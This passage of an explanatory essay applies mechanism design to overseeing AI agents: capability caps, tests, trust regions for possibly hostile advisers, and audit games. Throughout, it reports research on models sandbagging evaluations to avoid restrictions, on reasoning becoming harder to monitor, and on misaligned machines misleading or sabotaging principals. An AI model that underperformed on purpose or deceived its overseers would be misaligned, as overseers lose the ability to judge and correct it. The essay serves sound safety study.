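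Suppose she later gets a reading of the state that is right 51 percent of the time. She can offer a reward of a little over 50 whenever the action matches the reading. Matching the true state then raises the machine's expected reward by slightly more than 1, so even the hostile machine complies. An employer could hardly afford such a bonus, but a developer who can set rewards without spending money can offer it. If the reading can't distinguish the two states at all, it doesn't help her.

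In general, when the principal knows the machine's goals but not the state, rewards can support a plan of action if and only if the machine wouldn't gain, in total, from swapping the planned actions among the things it might learn. The hostile machine gains 2 by swapping its two actions. A machine that does slightly too much in every state gains nothing by swapping, so rewards can correct it. If the principal doesn't know the goals either, a second condition of the same kind applies to the agent's reports.

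### A cap on what the machine may do

Both simple cases use the same model of a machine that tends to overdo things. The state θ, which is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, is the action that is best for the principal, such as the right amount to spend on a repair. Her loss from an action *a* is (*a* − θ)², so doubling the error quadruples her loss. The machine observes θ exactly, but its target is θ + *b*, where *b* is its bias. The principal never sees θ, but she can set a cap, and the machine then takes the action θ + *b* or the cap, whichever is lower.

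With a bias of 0.25, her average loss is:

| Arrangement | Average loss |
|---|---|
| She does without the machine and always chooses 0.5 | 0.083 |
| The machine acts without limit | 0.0625 |
| The machine acts under a cap of 0.75 | 0.042 |

The cap binds whenever θ is above 0.5. Below that, the machine overshoots by 0.25 and her loss is 0.0625, the same as without a cap. Above it, the machine always takes 0.75, which is the best single action for those states because it is their midpoint. Her average loss there is only 0.021.

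For any bias *b* up to 0.5, the best cap is 1 − *b* and the average loss is *b*² − 4*b*³/3. At a bias of 0.5, the machine's preferred action is at least 0.5 in every state and the cap allows no more, so it always chooses 0.5 and its knowledge makes no difference. Without a cap, a machine with a bias above 0.29 is worse than no machine, so the cap makes machines with biases between 0.29 and 0.5 worth using.

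To set this cap, she has to see the action well enough to block anything above it, and she has to know the size of the bias but not its direction. If the machine might aim either 0.25 too high or 0.25 too low, she can permit only actions between 0.25 and 0.75. Only the limit in the direction of the machine's bias ever affects it, so her average loss is still 0.042.

A cap can only rule out actions. If she knows the bias is 0.25 and can also fine-tune the machine's reward, she can do better by adding a penalty of 0.5 per unit of action. The machine's payoff is then −(*a* − θ − 0.25)² − 0.5*a*, which is highest at *a* = θ, so she loses nothing. In general, a penalty of 2*b* per unit cancels a bias of *b*. But if the bias is really 0.35, a penalty set for 0.25 leaves the machine aiming 0.1 too high. Bergemann and colleagues study caps in their two single-agent cases. A cap is often a user's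 only option, since someone who rents a model can restrict its account but can't retrain it.

### When a low score earns more freedom

In the first case, a machine's ability is the highest action it can carry out. The principal knows how bias varies with ability, but not the ability of the machine in front of her, so she tests the machine and sets the cap according to its score.

Suppose two machines are equally likely. The weaker can carry out actions up to 0.8 and the stronger up to 1. One has a bias of 0.1 and the other 0.4. The table shows the principal's average loss when the stronger machine has the smaller bias and when it has the larger one.

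| What she has to go on | Stronger machine less biased | Stronger machine more biased |
|---|---|---|
| She knows which machine it is | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| She has a test that the stronger machine can fail on purpose | 0.042 | 0.047 |
| She has no test | 0.047 | 0.047 |

If the stronger machine is less biased, she should give it a cap of 0.9 and the weaker machine a cap of 0.6. The stronger machine gains by showing what it can do, and the weaker one can't imitate it, so the test serves her as well as knowing which machine she has.

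If the stronger machine is more biased, the principal would like to cap it at 0.6 and leave the weaker one to its own limit of 0.8. The stronger machine then deliberately fails the test and is allowed up to 0.8. Her average loss from it is then 0.088, which is more than she would lose without any machine. She does better to ignore the test and cap both machines at 0.708.

Bergemann and colleagues prove both results for any continuous range of abilities. A schedule of caps deters sandbagging only if the cap never falls as the score rises. When bias falls with ability, the caps she would set with full information meet this condition. When bias rises with ability, no schedule does better than a single common cap.

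If bias rises and then falls as ability increases, the best schedule gives some machines a common cap and others their own. Take three equally likely machines that can reach 0.8, 0.9 and 1, with biases of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.1. If the principal knew each machine's ability and bias, she would cap them at 0.8, 0.6 and 0.9. But the middle machine would then imitate the weakest to get its higher cap, so she gives those two a common cap of 0.684. The strongest can prove its ability and still gets 0.9.

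The direction of the relationship is therefore crucial, and she may be wrong about it. Suppose she sets caps of 0.6 and 0.9 because she believes the stronger machine is less biased, when it is really more biased. Her loss is then 0.064, compared with 0.047 without a test. This increase is over three times the reduction she gets from the test when she is right. She should use those two caps only if she is at least 77 percent sure of the direction, and set them closer together if she is less sure.

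Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have all published policies that require stronger safeguards for models with more dangerous abilities. Bergemann and colleagues interpret such policies as mechanisms that turn test scores into permissions. Where the safeguards restrict the model itself, a high score reduces its freedom, so a strategic model has a reason to score low. Bergemann and colleagues cite experiments in which models deliberately underperformed when they expected a high score to lead to restrictions or the removal of knowledge.

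Companies still have reason to run such tests. A model that isn't seeking more freedom will reveal its abilities even when a high score brings restrictions, and one that is seeking it may not notice that it is being tested. Testers can also make abilities harder to hide, for instance by adding a little random noise to the model's internal settings, which has exposed some sandbagging.

The model also ends after one action, while real permissions usually change as a principal gains experience. Tian (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, extends the framework to a continuing relationship, in which the principal can reward good conduct with more freedom later. The shortfall from the first best need not shrink steadily in this version, so a good mechanism won't necessarily give the agent steadily more freedom. Tian also shows that revealing the agent's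 type doesn't generally achieve the first best if the agent's actions remain hidden.

### Unsure how biased it is

In the second case, all machines can carry out any action and differ only in bias. The principal has a mean estimate of a machine's bias and some uncertainty around it. Bergemann and colleagues define interpretability as how tightly concentrated her belief is, measured by its variance, so lower variance means higher interpretability. Under this definition, watching how a model behaves can improve interpretability, just as examining its internal workings can.

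Suppose the bias is 0 or 0.5 with equal probability. Without a cap, the principal's average loss is 0.125. The best single cap is 0.646, which reduces the loss to 0.054. If she learns the bias before setting the cap, she sets no cap when the bias is 0 and a cap of 0.5 when it is 0.5, which reduces her average loss to 0.042.

The principal can't get this gain by asking the machine about its bias, because if she offered complete freedom to machines that report no bias, every machine would report none. Bergemann and colleagues prove that no menu of permissions does better than a single cap, provided that the cap is at least as high as the largest possible bias. The proof replaces each item on the menu with a cap that is equally good for the machine, and shows that this never hurts the principal. Caps that kept the machines honest would have to rise with the reported bias, but she wants them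 to fall, so a common cap in between serves her better.

With a mean bias *m* and variance *v*, the best cap is

1 − √(*m*² + *v*).

Lowering the squared mean bias therefore loosens the cap as much as lowering the variance by the same amount. A machine whose bias she knows to be 0.354 gets the same cap, 0.646, as the one whose bias is 0 or 0.5, but her average loss is 0.066 with the predictable machine and 0.054 with the unpredictable one.

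Bergemann and colleagues find that the two are complements in value, meaning that improving either is worth more when the other is already good. The table shows this for a bias that she either knows exactly or believes is equally likely to be 0.1 above or 0.1 below its mean. In the last column, she starts with the same uncertainty but reads the machine's bias before setting the cap.

| Mean bias | Bias known to equal the mean | Bias 0.1 above or below, not revealed | Bias 0.1 above or below, read before the cap is set |
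|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0087 | 0.0154 | 0.0147 |
| 0.3 | 0.0540 | 0.0549 | 0.0520 |
| 0.4 | 0.0747 | 0.0726 | 0.0687 |

A training process that removed the uncertainty would cut the principal's loss by 0.0067 at a mean bias of 0.1, but by only 0.0009 at a mean bias of 0.3. The reduction is larger at the lower bias because a better aligned machine gets more freedom, so its unpredictability matters more.

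At a mean bias of 0.4, the predictable machine is worse, because the cap limits the damage when the bias turns out to be 0.5, while a machine with a bias of 0.3 makes better use of its freedom. In general, slightly reducing the variance of the bias without changing its mean helps her only when the best cap is more than twice that mean.

Better alignment makes predictable training more valuable, but it makes reading the bias of a finished machine less valuable. The complementarity result covers only the first effect, because it compares training processes that produce more or less predictable machines. Reading a machine's bias can never hurt the principal, because she could ignore what she reads. In the table, the saving from reading it is less than 0.001 at a mean bias of 0.1, about 0.003 at 0.3 and about 0.004 at 0.4. For a modest, symmetric spread, the saving is roughly the mean bias times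 the variance. When the bias is small, the best cap binds in only a small share of states, so adjusting it precisely makes little difference.

Caps also affect which machines are worth building. In one of Bergemann and colleagues' examples, training that lowers the average bias also makes the bias less predictable. A developer who couldn't set a cap would stop training at a mean bias of about 0.31, with a standard deviation of 0.11. A developer who could set one would continue to a mean of 0.28 and accept a standard deviation of 0.20, because the cap limits the worst results.

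### How far anyone can read a model's goals

Recent research has made progress on understanding smaller parts of language models, though it doesn't measure anything like *b*. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026), an essay, argues that most of a model's neurons, the simple units that carry out much of its computation, are understandable. Researchers had long thought that most neurons mixed unrelated concepts. Counting each neuron's positive and negative activity separately, the essay estimates that roughly 90 percent in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job and that only 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. These figures come from preliminary audits and depend on what counts as one job. A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), also finds that short descriptions can capture what neurons do.

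Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers at Anthropic, reached a compatible result in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what neurons add to a model's output. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of the cases they sampled. One neuron in a Llama model adds the name John both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. A description of the inputs that activate it doesn't mention the name. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of them represented concepts related to the fact.

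These results concern concepts and facts. A principal could know what every neuron contributes and still not know whether the model will overspend, just as knowing every word in a contract doesn't tell her how a court will apply it. The number of neurons is also a problem. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token, or piece of text, to keep its predictions almost unchanged. Larger models need more neurons, though a smaller share of their total, and the largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest.

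The closest evidence on goals comes from models in which researchers planted hidden behaviours. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compared the neurons of these models before and after the training that planted the behaviours, which helped an auditor find them. An owner who suspects that a model acquired its bias in its original training has no clean version to compare it with.

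Developers sometimes try to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, but Shone and Dunlap found that most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A principal who relied on the treated model's low test score would underestimate what it could do, even if the model did not intend to deceive her. Examining the model's neurons can help correct that mistake, while repeated testing might not.

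A model's written reasoning is easier to read than its neurons. Many models reason in text before they answer, and that text sometimes reveals what they are trying to do. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) measured how well models reason without writing anything down and how well they can control what their written reasoning shows. Either ability could make the text less useful. Better initial training and some design changes improved unwritten reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on text written by models could increase control over written reasoning. Both abilities are imperfect measures of how easily a monitor can follow a model, but OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder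 to monitor* (2026), AI systems are losing several of the properties that make oversight possible.

Developers can partly reverse this trend. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes extra training that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its output. The training helped with all three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor. It uses no monitor, so it doesn't directly teach the model to fool one. However, reasoning can predict a model's answers well without revealing a goal that affects them only in rare situations.

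Anthropic's interpretability team once focused on explaining a model's mechanisms completely. It now gives priority to work with nearer uses, such as detecting misalignment that doesn't show in a model's written output (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. An owner could use a detector for such misalignment to decide when to tighten a permission, even without a complete account of the model's goals.

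The cap model gives an idea of how much an imperfect reading of the machine's bias helps. If she can tell with 80 percent accuracy whether the bias is 0 or 0.5, she sets a cap of 0.776 when the reading is 0 and 0.553 when it is 0.5, and her average loss falls from 0.054 to 0.050. That is only a third of the reduction she would get from a perfect reading. At 90 percent accuracy, she gets about three-fifths of it. Unlike the monitor of the agent's care in the project example, this reading has increasing returns to accuracy, because she adjusts the cap very little when the reading is unreliable. If the biased machine can always make the reading come out as 0, she learns no more from it than from the machine's own claim about its bias.

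### Actions nobody has listed

A principal who sets a cap must at least know what kind of action to limit. The economist Gabriel Carroll (2015) asked what she should do if the agent may have actions she has never thought of. He proved that if she judges a contract by the worst result it could bring, the best contract gives the agent a fixed share of the output.

The project that pays 100 with probability 0.8 under care and 0.4 without it shows why. Suppose care costs the agent 5 and she offers it a quarter of the proceeds. Taking care then earns the agent 20 − 5 = 15 on average. The agent will choose an unknown action only if that action earns it at least 15, so the project must bring in at least 60 on average. She keeps three-quarters, which is at least 45, whatever the unknown actions are, because the agent can raise its own pay only by raising hers.

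The guarantee is even stronger if rewards cost her nothing. She could then credit the agent with ten times the proceeds, and by the same reasoning the project must bring in at least 79.5.

But the argument rests on the assumption that the worst an action can do is bring in nothing. AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda, stresses that the result excludes actions such as corporate sabotage, which could severely harm the principal. Suppose one of the unknown actions costs the agent nothing and has a 90% chance of bringing in 100, but otherwise causes a loss of 1,000. If the agent's pay can't fall below zero, a quarter share gives it 22.5 on average, so it prefers this action to taking care. The principal loses 32.5 on average. Multiplying the reward doesn't help, because the agent shares the gains but not the loss.

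A training reward can be negative, so a developer could make the agent share the loss as well. This works only if she can measure the harm and can still impose the penalty afterward. Garrett's chemical reaction, which removes carbon dioxide and kills everyone, would leave no one to impose it.

AISI therefore doesn't want to rule out such actions when the agent is an AI, and asks, as an open problem, which mechanism best balances a lower probability of harm against a less useful model. A cap is one possible answer, because it forbids everything beyond a limit without requiring the principal to list the forbidden actions. It works only if the dangerous actions lie beyond the limit. A spending cap restricts how much money an agent can waste, but doesn't stop it from sending a harmful email that costs nothing.

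## Advice from a machine that may be hostile

An agent that only gives advice can hurt the principal only by misleading her, because she makes every decision. But she often can't check a recommendation before acting on it, so she has to decide how far to follow it. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) study an extreme version of this problem, in which the machine's goals are either identical to the principal's or the exact opposite, and she doesn't know which.

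### Choosing what the machine may distinguish

The principal decides which patients get a risky treatment, such as an operation for an irregular heartbeat. Treating a patient is worth 1 to her if the patient needs it and −1 if not, and leaving a patient untreated is worth 0. She knows from past records what share of each patient group needs the treatment. She shows the machine one further attribute, such as a pattern in the heartbeat, whose relation to need she doesn't know. The machine reports how need varies with the attribute, and she treats everyone whose reported chance of needing treatment is at least one half.

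The machine can lie, but its report must agree with the average need in each group and with how common the attribute is, because she can check both.

Suppose 40 percent of the patients in a single group need treatment. Without the machine, she treats nobody and gets 0. She then shows the machine an attribute that splits the patients 40/60, and the smaller part happens to contain exactly those who need treatment. If an aligned machine tells her so, she treats them and gets 0.4. A hostile machine instead reports that nobody in the smaller part needs treatment and that two-thirds of the larger part do. Two-thirds of 60 percent is 40 percent, so the report passes her check. She treats the larger part, none of whom need it, and gets −0.6.

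Now suppose only 25 percent of patients need treatment, and the attribute separates 1 percent of them from the other 99. To get the larger group treated, the machine would have to report that at least half of that group needs treatment. That would be at least 49.5 percent of all patients, which contradicts her records. So the machine can influence only the treatment of the 1 percent. If all of those patients need it, she can gain 0.01, and if none do, she can lose 0.01.

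Fudenberg and Liang recommend attributes that pick out rare segments of the population, because the rarer the segment, the fewer patients a hostile machine can harm. If 30 percent of patients need treatment and the principal will accept mistreating at most 10 percent, she can show the machine an attribute that isolates one segment of 10 percent or several rarer segments that add up to 10 percent.

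She is limiting the distinctions her own decisions can depend on, not the machine's knowledge. Both kinds of machine in this model already know how every attribute relates to need. A machine that works out a withheld attribute from other data gains nothing, as long as its report can refer only to the attributes she chose.

### The order in which she withdraws

The principal shows the machine nothing at what Fudenberg and Liang call the distrust point. At the trust point, she shows it an attribute that could let an aligned machine pick out every patient who needs treatment.

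Groups where between one-third and two-thirds of patients need treatment also have a hedge point. At the trust point, a hostile machine can choose which side of the split gets treated, as in the 40 percent example. To hedge, she makes the attribute just rare enough to remove that choice. If 40 percent need treatment, she isolates slightly less than 20 percent of patients. To get the rest treated, the machine would then have to report an average slightly above 40 percent, which she would reject.

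The table gives her worst and best payoffs in four groups. Where more than half of patients need treatment, she treats everyone by default and hedges by leaving a few untreated on the machine's advice. The last column gives the chance of hostility at which she should stop trusting the machine, if she weights the worst payoff by that chance and the best payoff by the chance that the machine is aligned.

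| Share needing treatment | Distrust | Hedge (worst, best) | Trust (worst, best) | Stops trusting at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.30 | 0, 0.60 | −0.35, 0.65 | 12.5% |
| 40% | 0 | −0.20, 0.20 | −0.60, 0.40 | 33% |
| 52% | 0.04 | 0, 0.08 | −0.48, 0.52 | 48% |
| 25% | 0 | none | −0.25, 0.25 | 50% |

As she grows more pessimistic, she hedges first in the group where 65 percent need treatment, because this lowers her best payoff by only 0.05 and raises her worst by 0.35. In the group where 52 percent need it, hedging lowers her best payoff by 0.44 and raises her worst by 0.48, so she hedges there only once hostility is almost as likely as alignment. In general, among groups with a hedge point, she starts with those furthest from an even split. Once the chance of hostility passes 50 percent, she stops using the machine in all groups at once.

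A principal who cares only about this weighted average would never isolate just 1 percent of patients in the group where 25 percent need treatment. If isolating 1 percent is worthwhile, isolating 25 percent is worth 25 times as much. Isolating the very rare segment makes sense for a principal who limits the harm she will accept.

The 50 percent rule also assumes that the isolated patients all need treatment in the best case and that none of them do in the worst case. Suppose she instead thinks there is a 25 percent chance that they all need it and a 75 percent chance that none do, in line with the average. An aligned machine then helps her 25 percent of the time and a hostile one harms her 75 percent of the time, so she should consult the machine only if the chance of hostility is below 25 percent.

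Knowing something about the attribute can move the threshold the other way. Fudenberg and Liang let her choose attributes that could prove that a patient needs treatment but not that a patient doesn't. If the average chance of needing treatment is 25 percent and the machine has an even chance of being hostile, her best choice isolates about 13 percent of patients and leaves everyone with at least a 13 percent chance of needing treatment. She then gains 0.134 at best and loses 0.098 at worst, because some of the patients a hostile machine picks out will need treatment anyway. With such attributes, she should keep using the machine until the chance of hostility reaches two-thirds.

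All of this depends on her checking the averages. If she didn't, a machine shown only the 1 percent attribute could tell her to treat the other 99 percent, and she could lose 0.51 instead of 0.01. Modest errors in her records do less damage when the segment is rare. With a true average of 25 percent, a machine shown the 1 percent segment can exploit her only if she would accept a reported average 24.5 points too high, compared with 12.5 points for a 25 percent segment. A treatment that nobody has tried has no records, so she can't make this check where a machine's discoveries might be most valuable.

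### A region of trust

Dworczak and Smolin (2026), in *Robust Trust*, remove the check. Their principal can't verify anything the machine reports, but she knows how well informed it is and the probability α that it is aligned. An aligned machine truthfully reports how likely it thinks each possible state of the world is. A misaligned one can report anything. She also has private evidence of her own, and she chooses the rule for acting on reports that maximises

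α × (her payoff from truthful reports) + (1 − α) × (her payoff from the most damaging reports).

Dworczak and Smolin prove that every optimal rule is equivalent to one with a trust region, a connected set of reports that she takes at face value and combines with her own evidence in the ordinary way. She replaces any report outside the region with the one inside it that would lead to the best decision if the original report were true. When there are two possible states, the region is a range of probabilities, and she moves any report outside it to the nearer end.

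A hostile machine does the most damage with extreme reports, because they move the principal furthest from the truth. Narrowing the range of reports she trusts limits this damage, but it also makes her discount an aligned machine's extreme reports, which are its most informative.

Their two-state example is a doctor deciding whether to send a patient for more tests. The patient is sick or healthy with equal probability, and the two possible mistakes are equally bad. The doctor has evidence from an interview, and the machine has read an X-ray. Each source on its own would give a probability of sickness that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If α is above one half, the lower end of the trust region is

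(√((1 − α)(1 + 2α)) − (1 − α)) / 2α,

and the upper end is 1 minus this. The table shows the region and how often the doctor decides correctly if a misaligned machine does its worst. On her own evidence alone, she is right 75 percent of the time.

| Chance of alignment | Trust region | Right, using the region | Right, believing every report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 only | 75.0% | 54.2% |
| 60% | 0.45 to 0.55 | 75.3% | 60.0% |
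| 75% | 0.36 to 0.64 | 76.7% | 68.8% |
| 90% | 0.24 to 0.76 | 79.7% | 77.5% |
| 100% | 0 to 1 | 83.3% | 83.3% |

Suppose there is a 75 percent chance that the machine is aligned, it reports a 95 percent probability of sickness, and the doctor's own evidence points to 30 percent. If she took the report at face value, the combined probability would be 89 percent and she would order the tests. Under the rule, she treats the report as 64 percent, so the combined probability is 43 percent and she doesn't order them. Whatever the machine reports, she won't order tests unless her own evidence puts the probability at 36 percent or higher.

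When the chance of alignment is 75 percent, the trust region gives only about a fifth of the improvement that a fully aligned machine would bring. Believing every report is worse than ignoring the machine unless the chance of alignment is above about 86 percent.

If missing a sick patient is worse than ordering needless tests, the trust region moves upward. The doctor then believes more of the high reports and is more sceptical of the low ones.

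Unlike a principal using Chen and colleagues' passing score, she doesn't need to commit to the rule in advance. Dworczak and Smolin show that if the sets of possible reports and possible private evidence are finite, the machine has a worst-case strategy against which the rule is her best response to every report. So she has no reason to depart from the rule once a report arrives.

She should also hide her own evidence from the machine. An aligned machine reports the same thing whether or not it sees her evidence, but a hostile one could use it to work out which lie would change her decision.

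### How much alignment is enough

In the doctor's example, the machine helps only if it is more likely than not to be aligned. Dworczak and Smolin prove that a chance of alignment above one half is always enough if any extra information would improve the principal's decision. With more possible states, a much lower chance can be enough. The threshold lies between 1/*N* and 1/2, where *N* is the number of states, and depends on what the machine knows.

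For example, suppose one of four components in an engine has failed, each equally likely, and the machine knows which. A mechanic who guesses finds the fault 25 percent of the time. If the machine has a 30 percent chance of being aligned, checking the component it names finds the fault at least 30 percent of the time. A hostile machine can name any of three wrong components, so its answer doesn't reliably reveal which one failed.

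With two components, following the same machine's advice might succeed only 30 percent of the time, while guessing succeeds half the time. The mechanic can't fix this by doing the opposite of what the machine recommends, because a hostile machine that expected this would tell the truth.

A principal who has only two options and no evidence of her own should usually either follow all of the machine's advice or ignore it. For example, if 25 percent of patients need treatment and the machine knows which ones, she should follow its advice only when the chance that it is aligned is above 75 percent, because a hostile machine could have her treat the other three-quarters instead. If she stopped it from recommending treatment for more than a quarter of patients, as Fudenberg and Liang's check does, a 50 percent chance of alignment would be enough.

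Knowing α protects the doctor in this model. Suppose she believes the machine is 90 percent likely to be aligned and uses a region of 0.24 to 0.76, but the true figure is 60 percent. She might then be right only 71.5 percent of the time, which is worse than working alone. Her region remains safe only if the true figure is above about 73 percent.

If she knows only a range for α and plans for the worst case, she should use the bottom of the range, because no rule does better when the machine is less likely to be aligned. If the bottom is 50 percent or lower, she should ignore the machine, however high the top is. Tests before deployment could narrow the range if the machine can't tell them from real work.

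### Handing over every problem, or one

Always following a machine's advice amounts to letting it decide. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) ask when a principal should do this if she is unsure of the machine's beliefs and goals. They find that it depends on how many kinds of problem she would hand over.

She will be willing to hand over every problem only if she and the machine are almost perfectly aligned. Herrmann and colleagues prove that if she learned exactly what the machine believes and wants, the machine must prefer one action to another whenever she then would. Whenever the machine thinks one event is more likely than another, she must also think it at least as likely as the other. Otherwise, their disagreement could itself become a problem she hands over, and the machine would choose the option she thinks is worse.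 The proof assumes that the machine is certain of its own beliefs and goals and that the range of possible actions is wide enough to produce such a problem.

A principal who knows what kind of problem is coming can accept more disagreement with the machine. In one example, she will be offered a bet that pays 1 if it rains, at a price she doesn't yet know. She thinks the chance of rain is 50 percent. The machine's estimate will be either 60 or 40 percent, and she is sure that it will rain if the estimate is 60 and won't if the estimate is 40. She should let the machine decide, whatever the price. At a price of 0.5, for instance, the machine bets only when it will rain.

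But at a price of 0.9, the machine turns down a bet that it thinks has a 60 percent chance of winning, though she would take it if she knew what the machine believed. This mistake leaves her no worse off than deciding for herself, because with only her own information she would also have turned the bet down.

A machine may also be useful because it has better options than its principal. Herrmann and colleagues compare Alice, who can open any of three boxes, with Bob, who can open the same three and two better ones. Both open a box only if its contents are worth at least zero on average. If each is offered one of their available boxes at random, with equal odds, Alice averages 0.67 and Bob 1.9. Alice would therefore gain by letting Bob choose for her even if he charged a fee of 1, though the fee would give him a motive that she doesn't share.

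Even an agent that tries to minimise the principal's payoff can be worth using if its worst option is better for her than what she can do alone. Suppose she can get 2 by herself, and the machine's worst option gives her 3. She doesn't need to know the machine's goals or the chance that it is aligned, but she does need to know every option it has. If one problem in 200 includes an action that gives her −200, a hostile machine will choose it, and her average will fall to just under the 2 she could get by herself.

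Herrmann and colleagues suggest that a principal could learn by trial whether to delegate to a machine when decisions are repeated and little is at stake. They model this as a choice between two options, each with a fixed average payoff. But the average payoff from delegating to a hostile, patient machine isn't fixed, because the machine can perform well on minor decisions until she gives it a major one.

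### How hostile is a misaligned machine?

Dworczak and Smolin assume the worst because misalignment can take many forms, without claiming that misaligned machines are hostile. Fudenberg and Liang treat the misaligned machine as hostile and leave partial alignment to later work.

The standard model of a partly aligned adviser comes from the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel (1982). It assumes the same preferences as the cap model, with a bias that the principal knows, but the machine can only send her a message about the best action. The machine would exaggerate if she believed exact figures, and would exaggerate more if she corrected for it, so only vague messages are credible.

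With a bias of 0.12, the machine can at best tell her whether the best action is above or below 0.26. Her average loss is then 0.035, compared with 0.083 without advice. She would do better still by letting the machine act without limit, despite its bias, because she would then lose only 0.014.

Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, put eight language models in the adviser's position and collected almost 40,000 messages. Most of the models gave precise reports, stating the true number plus their bias. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5 percent of reports were within 0.002 of that sum. A principal who knows the bias can subtract it and recover nearly all the information. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff made very little difference.

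The models varied in their ability to be strategic. When told how many intervals the theory predicts, the four reasoning models named a correct interval in 20 to 99 percent of messages, while the other four almost never did. But even the reasoning models didn't use such intervals unprompted, and they had no reason to. The principal in the experiment was a statistical program fitted to the messages each model sent, and being vague usually lowered the model's payoff. Hasani Balyani and colleagues therefore note that the results don't show what the models would do if vagueness raised their payoff. The bias also came from a prompt, so the experiment reveals little about goals acquired in training.

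The doctor's example can show how mistaking this kind of adviser for an enemy leads to worse decisions. Suppose the chance of alignment is 75 percent, and a misaligned machine is either hostile or just adds 0.12 to the probability it reports, up to a maximum of 1. The table shows how often the doctor decides correctly.

| If the machine is misaligned, it | Believes every report | Uses the trust region |
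|---|---|---|
| Does its worst | 68.8% | 76.7% |
| Adds 0.12 | 83.0% | 80.1% |

She loses about 3 points through unnecessary suspicion and about 8 through misplaced trust. If these were the only two rules available, she should use the trust region whenever more than about 27 percent of misaligned machines are hostile. The models in the experiment behaved like the machine in the second row, but that is weak evidence about a more capable machine with more to gain by deceiving her.

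The degree of hostility also matters if the user consults several machines. Collina and colleagues' guarantee requires some weighted average of the machines' goals to be close to hers. If every machine's goals are the opposite of hers, so is every weighted average of them, and competition gives her no protection. When the machines' goals differ from hers in different ways, she can do better than the guarantee. In the cases whose outcomes Collina and colleagues computed, the user always did at least as well as the theory predicted, and sometimes much better.

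A machine can also mislead without any bias. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026) had 162 people who reported medical training or experience answer questions from the American medical licensing exam, read a model's analysis, and answer again. Accuracy rose from 45.7 to 57.5 percent, but in 2.81 percent of cases participants switched from a right answer to a wrong one. Participants who started with the right answer switched to a wrong one 10.3 percent of the time when the model's answer was wrong and 5.6 percent of the time when it was right.

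In one case, a patient had earwax but reported hearing well. A participant abandoned the correct answer because the model had stressed that the wax might be causing unnoticed hearing loss. Everyone in the study read an analysis, so some of the switches may just have been second thoughts. Still, participants' explanations often pointed to the model's wording or apparent authority.

Dworczak and Smolin recommend setting a rule in advance for using a machine's output, instead of judging case by case how far to trust it. A doctor, for example, could write down her own estimate first and then let the machine's probability move it only as far as the trust region allows. The rule limits the effect of the reported number, but the explanation that comes with it may still sway her.

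## Audits and penalties

A trust region limits the damage that a misleading machine can do, but it doesn't make misleading anyone costly to the machine. A principal who can sometimes find out what a machine did can also punish it. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, assumes that people break a law when they expect to gain more from it than from any other use of their time and resources. For an agent that is indifferent to risk, misconduct then doesn't pay as long as

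chance of detection × penalty > gain from misconduct.

If an agent gains 1 from misconduct, a penalty of 4 deters it when the chance of detection is above 25 percent, and a penalty of 100 deters it when the chance is above 1 percent. The principal needs to know only the most the agent could gain by misbehaving, not everything it wants. But detection costs money. American governments spent over $3 billion on police and courts in 1965, and Becker asked how many offences a society should tolerate, given the cost of preventing them.

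### An auditor with its own incentives

A principal who uses AI agents may have another AI check the agents' work, but that AI will check only as much as its rewards encourage it to. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models this as a game between a solver, which does the task, and an auditor, which decides whether to send the solver's work for a full review.

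The solver gains something extra from misconduct. For example, training on people's ratings may have taught it that a persuasive wrong answer does better than admitting ignorance. It gets a reward unless an audit catches it misbehaving, in which case it gets a penalty. The auditor gets a reward for catching misconduct, loses some amount for every audit, and loses a further amount for a false alarm, meaning any audit of good work.

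No pair of fixed choices by the auditor and the solver is stable. If the auditor never audits, the solver misbehaves, which makes auditing worthwhile. But the solver behaves well if it is always audited, and the audits are then wasted. In equilibrium, both choose at random, each with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between its two options.

If the solver behaves well with probability *p*, an audit earns the auditor (1 − *p*) × catch reward − *p* × false-alarm cost − audit cost on average. This is zero when

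*p* = (catch reward − audit cost) / (catch reward + false-alarm cost).

If the auditor audits with probability *q*, misconduct costs the solver *q* × (reward − penalty) on average. This equals the solver's gain when

*q* = gain from misconduct / (reward − penalty).

Suppose the auditor gains 1 for catching misconduct, loses 0.2 for each audit and loses a further 0.6 for a false alarm. The solver then behaves well half the time. Halving the loss per audit raises this to 56 percent of the time. If misconduct gains the solver 1 and the gap between the solver's reward and penalty is 4, the auditor audits a quarter of the work. Doubling the gap to 8 halves the audit rate and leaves the solver's conduct unchanged.

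A heavier penalty does not improve the solver's conduct because the auditor responds by auditing less. The solver's conduct depends only on the auditor's rewards, and the auditor's conduct depends only on the solver's rewards. The table compares this game with one in which the principal sets the audit rate herself. Its last column uses the values from Agarwal and colleagues' toy example: 1 for good work without an audit, 0.5 for misconduct that an audit catches, −0.3 for an audit of good work, and −1 for misconduct that nobody catches. They intend these numbers mainly as a ranking.

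| Who sets the audit rate | Gap between reward and penalty | Share audited | Good conduct | Uncaught misconduct | Principal's average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
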